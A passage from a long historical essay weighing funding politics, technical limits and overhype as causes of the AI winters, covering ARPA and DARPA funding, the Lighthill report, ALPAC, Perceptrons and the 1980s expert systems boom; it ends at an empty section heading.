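# What caused the AI winters: overhype, funding politics or technical limits?

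## What an AI winter is, and how far funding politics explains the American cuts of the 1970s

An AI winter is a period of years in which both funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply. A slump in the share prices of AI companies is not enough. Most accounts name two winters, the first from 1974 to 1980 and the second starting in 1987 and ending in either 1993 or 2000, depending on the account. AI researchers adopted the term in 1984, after the first winter, to warn that the boom of the 1980s might end badly.

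Artificial intelligence takes its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. For most of the next thirty years, the field's leading researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which a program reasons by applying written rules to symbols that stand for things in the world. A smaller group studied neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Most AI today is based on neural networks. The Defense Department's research agency, called ARPA until 1972 and then DARPA, was the main early funder of American AI.

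People have attributed the loss of funding to funding politics, technical limits or overhype. Funding politics means reasons that lie with the funder, such as a new law, a tighter budget or a quarrel. A technical limit is something the methods or computers of the time could not do, regardless of what anyone promised or paid. Overhype means publicly promising more than the methods of the time could deliver by the stated date.

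Each cause should leave different evidence. If politics caused a cut, the cut should follow a change at the funder, and neighboring fields that had promised nothing should lose money in the same years. If a technical limit caused it, the cut should follow a research result, such as a program that handles small problems but fails on larger ones. Overhype is harder to isolate, because funders judge results against promises. The evidence for it would be a cut that follows a missed promise even though the research had gone fairly well.

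### How ARPA paid for AI in the 1960s

In 1962 ARPA set up an Information Processing Techniques Office to support computing research, under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the office had no outside peer review. A program manager had to persuade only the head of the office and the head of the agency. Contracts ran for several years, so graduate students could count on funding until they finished their doctorates. The office gave large blocks of money to a few centers, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University. Its budget, which covered all of computing, grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970.

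AI's share came with few conditions. According to the National Research Council, an MIT project on time-sharing (letting many people use one computer at once) spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes big contracts awarded on a handshake. He quotes Philip Agre, a former MIT graduate student, who thought that if AI was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master."

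Haigh also explains why the arrangement was fragile. The early work was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and had produced no technology with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors. A change of attitude in one Pentagon office could therefore hurt all the leading laboratories at once.

### What the Mansfield Amendment changed

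Many accounts of the first winter start with the Mansfield Amendment, a limit on military research that Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana sponsored during the Vietnam War. The National Research Council correctly dates it to 1969, while Haigh puts the legal change in 1973. Congress enacted the limit as section 203 of Public Law 91-121, approved on November 19, 1969. The section barred the Defense Department from spending the act's funds on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

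That act authorized money for fiscal year 1970 only. On October 7, 1970, Congress replaced its rule with a much softer test in section 204 of Public Law 91-441 (1970). A project now needed only "a potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense. The softer test covered money from any act. It also lasted, since the notes in Justia's *2013 US Code* trace a standing provision of federal law back to it. The strict rule therefore governed a single budget year and ended more than three years before the first winter is supposed to have begun. Nor did it forbid basic research outright, as Roland (2002) suggests in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's computing program of the 1980s. A basic project could pass if its manager could tie it to a military task.

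At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Defense Department had applied the rule. GAO reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970) that the department had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and that the armed services had disqualified 434 of them. The Air Force gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects. ARPA reviewed its 403 research projects and disqualified none.

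The auditors were unimpressed by ARPA's procedure, under which ARPA required at least one military application per project but never defined a military function. They questioned several projects, including a plan to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioral scientists, which they thought a better fit for the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). Officials in the military services told them that the right wording could make nearly any project count as relevant. ARPA's director, however, testified to Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project for military value in late 1967 and early 1968, and that the law mainly required them to put each project's relevance in writing.

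A law that cancelled none of ARPA's projects in 1970 cannot by itself explain the cuts to AI laboratories in 1974. Its indirect effects are easier to document. Physics Today reported in 1970 that the Defense Department was going further than the law required by stopping some projects funded with money from earlier years. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, later recalled that the amendment "forced us to generate considerable paperwork." Roland also quotes him as saying that the office had to take on more development work so that it could defend its mix of projects, and that its AI requests to Congress emphasized possible impact over theory.

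Roberts had his own reasons for tightening oversight. He gave AI a formal program with its own budget line, which invited questions from above. The National Research Council concluded that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much" in this period. However, the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew.

### Heilmeier and the budgets of the mid-1970s

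A sharper change came in 1975, when George Heilmeier became DARPA's director. He was an electrical engineer who had worked at the electronics company RCA and then at the Pentagon. He asked of every proposal what was new in it, what would count as success, and what the milestones were. He mocked DARPA as "NSF West," meaning it behaved like a second NSF on the Pentagon's side of the Potomac. By his own account, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon." He sent back contracts that lacked deliverables.

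The computing office's spending then shifted toward applied work. According to Roland, the office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied work around 1970. In the budget for fiscal 1980, the shares were 42% and 58%. The National Research Council dates the shift earlier, with applied work already above half in the early 1970s. Heilmeier held the office's total budget flat from 1975 to 1977 while American consumer prices rose by about an eighth, so the budget bought less each year.

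Funding also fell for other fields. Heilmeier's successor, Robert Fossum, told Congress in 1981 that DARPA's total funding, in constant dollars, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. The Defense Department's support for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. Mathematicians had not promised to build thinking machines, so their losses in the same years are the best evidence that something at the funder besides AI's own record was pushing budgets down.

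The National Research Council tabulates federal AI spending by year only from 1984, so it has no yearly figures to support its judgment that the three big university laboratories lost little. That judgment also refers mainly to the Roberts years, before Heilmeier cut back basic AI research. One laboratory, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), clearly suffered. After James Lighthill's critical 1973 report on British AI, the Defense Department set up its own panel, the American Study Group, which raised some of the same doubts. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, to which SRI had committed heavily.

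Funding politics only partly explains Heilmeier's decisions. His arrival changed the leadership of the funding agency, and he brought with him the distrust of open-ended military spending that Vietnam had left in Washington. But he asked researchers about results, and those with good answers did well under him. Robert Kahn, whose computer networks the armed forces were already using, had no trouble satisfying him. Heilmeier also backed special computers for running LISP, the main AI programming language, and a simulated Navy command center, so he was not simply trying to get rid of AI.

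### Speech Understanding Research

The Speech Understanding Research program is the clearest case of a program that had a stated goal, was tested and was cancelled. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. According to the National Research Council, he wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 English words. His advisory board, which included Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, recommended a far more modest goal. The system would need to handle only 1,000 words on a restricted subject, and only for a limited set of speakers in quiet surroundings. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow that with another five years.

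Carnegie Mellon, SRI and three other organizations got the main contracts. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, and the one called HARPY came closest to the goals and may even have exceeded them. HARPY's designers had specified in advance which sentences might be spoken, so the program only had to find the one that best matched the sound. This worked well in the test, but the program understood English only when the words came in an order its designers had foreseen.

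By the usual account, DARPA's managers had hoped for a machine that could take spoken commands from a pilot, and believed that the researchers had promised them one. They got a laboratory system for a small set of sentences. Nobody had worked out the details of the test in 1971, so the two sides had no agreed way to judge whether the program had succeeded. Some researchers, and some of DARPA's own managers, decided that it had failed. DARPA dropped the planned second phase, and its statement to Congress for fiscal year 1978 lists speech understanding among its terminated programs. The program held demonstrations in 1976, so it cannot have been cancelled as a whole in 1974, as some histories say, and its cancellation cannot have set off a winter that year.

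All three causes contributed to this. The technical limit was speed. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon under the program, moved to IBM in 1975 and developed a 1,000-word recognizer. It needed roughly an hour on a large mainframe to decode one spoken sentence, so a talking cockpit was still far off. A new director also enforced benchmarks.

But the difference between what the advisory board had written down and what DARPA's managers thought they had been promised seems to have been the deciding factor. The research had not reached a dead end. Hidden Markov models, the statistical methods that the Bakers brought to the program, later became the basis of commercial dictation software. When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

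### Moravec's account, and three historians

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, thought the same thing had happened across the field. He told Daniel Crevier, who published a history of AI in 1993, that his colleagues' first promises to DARPA were much too optimistic and their results fell well short. Yet nobody felt able to promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more each time. Eventually, Moravec said, some people at DARPA lost patience and talked of teaching certain researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing.

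This is a recollection, given years later by someone on the receiving end, of what people inside DARPA supposedly said. But it does fit the speech program and some of the public promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that computers would duplicate the problem-solving abilities of the brain within a decade, and by 1970 they had not. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, ARPA "sobered up" and began to cut because the new decade had opened without the promised machines.

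ARPA's computing budget rose throughout the 1960s even as researchers made exaggerated claims, so hype alone does not easily explain the later cuts. Exaggeration did not hurt their funding while the officials who approved contracts shared their hopes, but it did once officials who asked for milestones took over. On this reading, hype left researchers exposed to cuts, and the change of officials determined when the cuts came.

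Historians weigh these elements differently, perhaps partly because they wrote at different times and from different positions. Pamela McCorduck published the first major history, *Machines Who Think*, in 1979, before anyone spoke of an AI winter, and she was not trying to explain a downturn. Her account of the 1977 international AI conference describes a field that had grown from ten Dartmouth pioneers to nearly 1,000 registrants, though a few laboratories still dominated it. Crevier wrote after the collapse of the late 1980s, when a cycle of promise and disappointment was easy to see, and he used Moravec's story to explain how the cycle worked. Nils Nilsson, who wrote *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), was an AI researcher who spent much of his career at SRI, one of the laboratories that DARPA's shift had hurt. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh counts him among the insiders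 who build the story of AI around shifts in government funding.

### Was there a first winter at all?

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides of a 2023 talk, Haigh says that the AI winter of the 1990s was real but that the first one never happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI within the computing society ACM. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter. Its membership grew by roughly 19% a year from 1969 to 1973 and 23% a year from then to mid-1978. ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

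He also counts uses of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in Google's database of English-language books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. This is weaker evidence, since books that attack AI use the phrase as often as books that praise it. A third sign is that American researchers founded an independent national association for AI in 1979, which they would have been unlikely to do if the field were dying.

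Membership in SIGART, however, shows only an interest in AI. Paying annual dues doesn't show that a member had a grant, a laboratory or a job in AI, and many members worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them. Membership could double even if DARPA halved its funding for basic research. Haigh grants that researchers at the "highly visible sites" may have been suffering, and points out that they were the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as the whole field's. He suspects that student numbers, conference attendance and publications would show the same growth as SIGART, but he presents the membership count as a first step. Yearly figures for total AI spending in the 1970s, from all agencies and from industry, would test his argument properly.

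Even without that series, the American 1970s do not meet half of the definition of a winter, because interest rose. Funding was cut, but only in some areas. The budget of DARPA's computing office did not keep up with inflation, the office moved from basic to applied work, and speech and robotics research lost funding directly. Work in other areas continued throughout the period. Stanford researchers began MYCIN, a program to help physicians diagnose blood infections, in 1972 and finished it in 1980. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists, and companies spent heavily on such systems in the decade that followed.

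## Technical limits: what ALPAC, Perceptrons, Dreyfus and Lighthill showed

Between 1965 and 1973, four sets of critics argued that AI had reached the limits of its methods. Later accounts connect most of these critiques with the first winter. But a technical limit explains a loss of funding only if the limit was real and sponsors acted on it, and the four cases differ in both respects.

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

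In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, hired Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher teaching at MIT, to look at the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he noted that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had got quick results on easy cases and then stalled. He compared calling this progress toward intelligence to saying that the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon.

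Dreyfus thought AI research stalled because people do not think by following rules. A good chess player notices that part of the board looks weak or promising before starting to calculate, rather than running through every move. Someone who hears an ambiguous sentence usually takes it the right way without noticing the other reading. A programmer who wants a machine to do the same has to write rules for which facts matter in which situation, but each rule needs a further rule about when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and years of practice involve them in a situation before they start to reason about it. He developed the argument at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

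Seymour Papert of MIT's AI laboratory replied in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misdescribing particular programs, and of concluding that no computer could ever do what a few of them had failed to do. By then AI researchers were also mocking Dreyfus for losing a chess game in 1967 to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, after writing that no program could play even amateur chess. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. The game did refute his paper if it was read as a forecast about chess, but it hardly weakened his main argument, since Mac Hack won by searching through moves, which Dreyfus had never denied a computer could do.

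Dreyfus was largely right about written rules. Symbolic AI never captured common sense in them, and the programs that now recognize faces and speech learn from examples. But those programs run on ordinary computers, so he had found a limit of one method, not the limit on all computers that his title, *What Computers Can't Do*, claimed.

There is no good evidence that anyone lost a grant because of Dreyfus. ARPA's computing budget kept growing after his RAND paper. He may have had more effect on researchers. In the 1970s they became more interested in how to represent knowledge, which Haigh attributes partly to criticism from Dreyfus and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

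### ALPAC and machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said useful machine translation might be three to five years away. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and they went on to spend about $20 million on the field.

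The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation at MIT, explained in 1960 why the next step was so hard. He gave the example of the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child who finds a lost toy box. An English reader knows at once that this pen is an enclosure for children, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Grammar and a dictionary don't supply that fact, so a program would need to know the usual sizes of things, and much else about the world, to choose the right word in another language.

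In 1964 the sponsors asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), compared machines with human translators and came down firmly on the side of the humans:

- **Quality.** In one test that the committee cited, people reading raw machine translations were 10% less accurate, 21% slower and 29% lower in comprehension than people reading human translations. Correction by an editor narrowed the gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%.
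- **Speed and cost.** When the Georgetown group tried to produce usable text in 1962, it had to have people correct the output. The corrected version took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.
- **Demand.** The committee found no shortage of translators for the machines to relieve.

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation," but it did not ask the government to abandon the subject. It recommended aids for human translators, such as better dictionaries. It also recommended steady support for computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, as a science, without requiring researchers to promise translations in return. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics.

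Researchers in the field called the report biased and shortsighted. In his 1996 retrospective, *ALPAC: the (in)famous report*, John Hutchins, the main historian of machine translation, found the committee's judgment of existing systems largely fair but its outlook narrow. The committee had considered only the needs of American government agencies, which mostly wanted Russian translated into English. It ignored countries and companies that had to publish in several languages. Some of these later found uses for imperfect systems. By 1977 a Canadian program was translating weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences.

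American funding for machine translation fell steeply after 1966, and Hutchins concluded that the ALPAC report virtually ended research on it in the United States for more than a decade. The decline had begun earlier, when Georgetown lost its government support in 1963, and a few projects continued into the 1970s. Still, this is the clearest case of AI researchers losing funding because of a technical limit. The sponsors stopped paying after the machines did badly in a test they had ordered. Missed promises made the result look worse, but a program that translated well in 1966 would have survived even if Dostert's prediction had been a few years out. The cuts were confined to machine translation, so 1966 was not the start of an AI winter.

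### *Perceptrons* and the neural networks

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, the best-known early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of such machines. Its most famous example is exclusive-or, a function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on.

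Take a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or it must satisfy four inequalities:

- Both inputs off, unit off: 0 ≤ t
- First input on, unit on: w₁ > t
- Second input on, unit on: w₂ > t
- Both inputs on, unit off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training will find them.

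The book went well beyond this. Minsky and Papert studied machines that pass a grid of black and white points through a layer of fixed detectors, each covering only some of the points, and then add up the detectors' weighted outputs. They asked how many points the largest detector must cover for the machine to recognize a given property. For parity (whether the number of black points is odd), it must cover the whole grid. Exclusive-or is parity on a grid of two points. For connectedness (whether a black figure is all in one piece), the number grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Such machines were supposed to work by combining small local clues, but they could not recognize some quite simple properties that way.

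These theorems still hold, but they apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Adding a second layer makes exclusive-or possible: one unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third switches on when the first fires and the second does not. Rosenblatt knew that networks with more layers could do more, but he lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert suspected, wrongly, that the extension to more layers would prove "sterile," though they said plainly that this was an intuition. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which trains the inner layers by passing the error at the output back through the network.

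The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and reported in *Social Studies of Science* in 1996 that neural network research was in trouble well before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to find a way to train several layers and had turned to signal processing, where single-layer devices were useful. Charles Rosen's group at SRI, which had built perceptron-like machines, was moving to symbolic AI and robots. Meanwhile, symbolic researchers were winning the large ARPA contracts. A smaller number of people, including Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Olazaran argued that the popular story that the book killed neural network research for fifteen years took shape afterward, as part of the field's official history.

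The publication of *Perceptrons* in 1969 therefore cannot have started the decline, though Minsky and Papert had been circulating their arguments since the mid-1960s and could have discouraged sponsors before then. Much of the talent and support moved from neural networks to symbolic programs rather than leaving AI, so the decline was a winter for Rosenblatt's side of the field but not for AI as a whole.

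### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The last of the four critiques covered the whole field. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, spent about two months reading AI papers and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science in Britain, published it with replies by other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

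Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, machines that take over a definite task from people, such as reading print or working out a chemical's structure. Category C was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both a "bridge" and "building robots," lay between them. It covered programs that imitate some human ability, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job or explaining how the brain does it. He thought A and C had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped for. He thought the bridge was failing, and that without it there was no single subject called AI. He expected automation to merge with engineering and brain modeling with biology over the next 25 years.

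Lighthill blamed the disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn. Looking two turns ahead, one for each side, means examining 30 × 30 = 900 positions, which a computer that examined 1,000 positions a second would finish in under a second. Looking four turns ahead means 810,000 positions and would take about 14 minutes. Looking eight turns ahead means about 656 billion positions and would take nearly 21 years. A machine thirty times faster could look only one turn further ahead in the same time.

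The same arithmetic applied to proving theorems from axioms, where the program must try many combinations of statements. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. He praised Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss a table-top world of colored blocks in ordinary English. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold even a slow conversation about the blocks, and he expected the method to fail on any much wider subject.

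John McCarthy, who had helped organize the Dartmouth workshop and was now at Stanford, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974) that Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, whoever or whatever solves the problem. A chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. He also wrote that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" in AI ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex whose reply appeared alongside Lighthill's survey, made much the same point and added that the field's useful programming languages had come from the category Lighthill wanted to drop.

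Heuristics and pruning did help. Chess programmers already used a method called alpha-beta, which skips a line of play once it is clear that the opponent would never allow it. In the best case, this cuts the eight-turn search from 656 billion final positions to about 1.6 million and still picks the same move. But the number keeps multiplying as the search goes deeper, so pruning only delays the explosion. Researchers had long known of the problem, which was a fair complaint about Lighthill's history of the field, but the complaint did not show what they could do about it. Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet see how a program might develop its own heuristics.

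McCarthy also conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general methods for proving theorems, and that inventors of grand problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. He had also bet £250 on better computer chess by 1978, and lost when the Scottish chess master David Levy won the match that settled the bet. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

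So the limit was real for the general-purpose programs of 1972. But it did not follow that basic research should stop, since a field with an unsolved central problem may need more of it. Lighthill was also an unreliable judge of what was feasible. He called the recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach," but neural networks could recognize handwritten digits by the end of the 1980s.

In 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three opponents: McCarthy, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy later recalled using an example from Lighthill's own field. Physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it, he argued, so there was no reason to expect AI to be quicker. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC cut the exchange, which McCarthy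 regretted because he thought it would have shown viewers how willing Lighthill was to give up on a science.

### Why the report came when it did, and what it cost

Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, asked Lighthill for the report, though some accounts say Parliament ordered it. According to *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, Flowers made the request on a personal basis after reading a draft of the council's official review of computing, which had marked machine intelligence for more support. Nobody put Lighthill's survey to the full council, so the council's official policy still favored AI.

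The council had a practical problem with Edinburgh, the leading British center, which wanted an expensive American computer while its AI department was quarreling. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes friction over administrative work and access to machines. Gregory left in 1970, and the university considered moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist turned brain researcher, and his group out of Michie's department. When the council invited comments on the survey, Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill against Michie, and the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham mostly did too.

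The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers to find out how independent the survey had been, and concluded in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Agar also found a motive unrelated to Edinburgh. Throughout his career Lighthill had held that the best research stays close to practical problems, so a category defined by having no practical use was bound to offend him. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. He cites Agar's article for this, but a preliminary steer does not mean that the council had decided the verdict in advance.

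One letter that Agar quotes does give some support to Haigh's view. In 1982 Lighthill told the council's chairman that his report had allowed the university to reorganize, with AI work going on "very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines." This shows that Lighthill was pleased with the outcome ten years later, but it doesn't prove that Flowers had asked for it in 1971.

The timing also suggests that the funder's own concerns played a part. Lighthill ran no experiments, and the people he criticized already knew the limits he described. Those limits alone cannot explain why British AI lost support after 1973 rather than five years earlier, but the quarrel at Edinburgh and the request for an expensive computer can. Money was also tighter in Britain. Lighthill remarked that American scientists with military sponsors had enough money to hide their disagreements, and that a poorer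 country did not.

The damage was serious, though accounts of it vary. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. The encyclopedia entry *AI winter* says the report led to the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, yet it also lists Essex and Sussex, both in England, among the universities where research continued. Nobody seems to have published yearly figures for British AI grants that would show the size of the fall. Edinburgh kept its AI work but ended the decade short of people and equipment. In 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed the field for the council and recommended that Edinburgh receive a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities." Large-scale support returned only with the government's Alvey program, which began in 1983.

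## Overhype: the expert systems boom of the 1980s and its collapse

When AI funding recovered in the early 1980s, much of it went to expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose group had built MYCIN, said a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional. Companies and governments spent heavily on that idea for several years before most of them stopped.

### How an expert system works

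An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that uses it. The knowledge is a list of rules. The program, called an inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of a particular case. Here is a rule for assembling a computer, much simplified from one that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used:

> IF a disk drive has no place yet, and a disk cabinet has an empty top space, THEN put the drive in that space and connect it to its controller.

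The engine looks for a rule whose conditions all hold, carries out its actions and adds the results to the facts. Once it has placed the drive, the facts include a connection that needs a cable, so the rule for choosing the right cable now applies. The engine repeats this process until no rule applies. MYCIN worked backward, starting from a possible diagnosis and looking for facts to support it.

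Knowledge engineers collected the rules by interviewing a specialist, drafting rules, running them on test cases and tracing each mistake back to the rule that caused it. The engine did not depend on the subject, so Feigenbaum's group could take the medical rules out of MYCIN and offer the rest, as EMYCIN, to anyone with rules for another subject. Start-ups were soon selling similar products.

### XCON and its savings

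Customers chose the parts for each of DEC's VAX computers, and someone had to check that the parts fitted together and that no cable was missing. DEC had tried and failed to write an ordinary program for this. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon proposed an expert system. The manager he met did not believe in it enough to pay, so McDermott offered to build a simple prototype within a few months. His program, later named XCON, had 480 rules in its first release. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems described how XCON had cut months from VAX delivery times.

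Accounts disagree about whether XCON saved DEC $40 million a year or $40 million over six years. The yearly figure has better support. The University of Auckland course notes *Configuring the Computer System* attribute it to DEC and cite *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 article by two DEC employees, Barker and O'Connor. Haigh also gives a yearly figure, more than $40 million, but it covers both XCON and a related system. DEC was estimating its own success, so its figure may be too high.

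Other firms generalized from this one example, and by 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. Feigenbaum helped found three companies, and two more came out of MIT to sell computers designed for the AI language Lisp. But working systems were scarce. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, a 1987 paper by Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, described its system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

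### Fear of Japan

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck responded with a book, *The Fifth Generation* (1983). Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the U.S. government invested massively in expert systems. Feigenbaum, whose companies stood to gain from such a program, wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future."

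DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland's history, describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar program. The program offered the Army robotic vehicles, Air Force pilots an automated assistant, and the Navy battle management software. The plan sent to Congress, quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, projected "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack.

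DARPA's managers disagreed about making such promises. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought it was futile to predict what uncertain research would lead to. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, also knew the work was uncertain, but he was willing to name applications, and he sold the program to Washington. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects.

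Britain responded with the Alvey program, a £350 million effort to keep the country competitive in computing. Alvey revived British AI research, but the government did not fund a second phase.

American companies also formed a government-backed research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its most ambitious project was Cyc, in which Douglas Lenat set out to write down everyday knowledge as rules and facts until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. Lenat thought this would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh says Cyc had 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but 400 people would have finished 2,000 person-years of work in five years, so those figures probably describe the whole consortium. MCC was collapsing by 1994, when Cyc moved to a private company. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's plan for it never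 succeeded.

### The 1984 panel

In August 1984, near the height of the boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin on whether the boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired it. The published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), lists the other speakers as Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine, Roger Schank of Yale, Ron Ohlander of DARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State, and John McDermott, who had built XCON. Some later accounts say Marvin Minsky joined Schank in warning of a collapse, but Minsky was not on the panel.

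Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing had collapsed because its "autonomous vehicles fail to roll." In this scenario, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere and Japan's government had pulled out at once. Every start-up had failed, large companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger had lost interest, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter," after nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think this collapse, or even a milder version, was likely.

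The panelists disagreed about whether disappointed expectations would cost the field its funding. John McDermott doubted it. He said that the customers he met had modest hopes, and that someone who got a useful program that fell short of a dream would be better informed, not angry. Schank thought that the press and the public hardly mattered but that big business did. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and he expected the companies' presidents to complain to officials well above DARPA when those groups disappointed. Schank admitted that he had helped raise expectations. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do it in ten years.

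Chandrasekaran expected an "AI dusk" rather than a winter, with the bubble shrinking but not bursting. He worried that people believed AI needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or faster machines. Ohlander expected many failures and a shakeout among makers of AI hardware and expert systems, but also enough successes to keep government money coming. Asked whether DARPA might drop AI projects as abruptly as it had dropped speech understanding in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances at "nil."

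An exchange with the audience now looks more revealing than most of the forecasts. When someone asked which expert systems besides XCON were actually working, John McDermott named several, including the Drilling Advisor, but could not say how much anyone used them or what they saved. He also knew of others in use at DEC, and he said the list would be much longer in a few years.

### Checking the worst case

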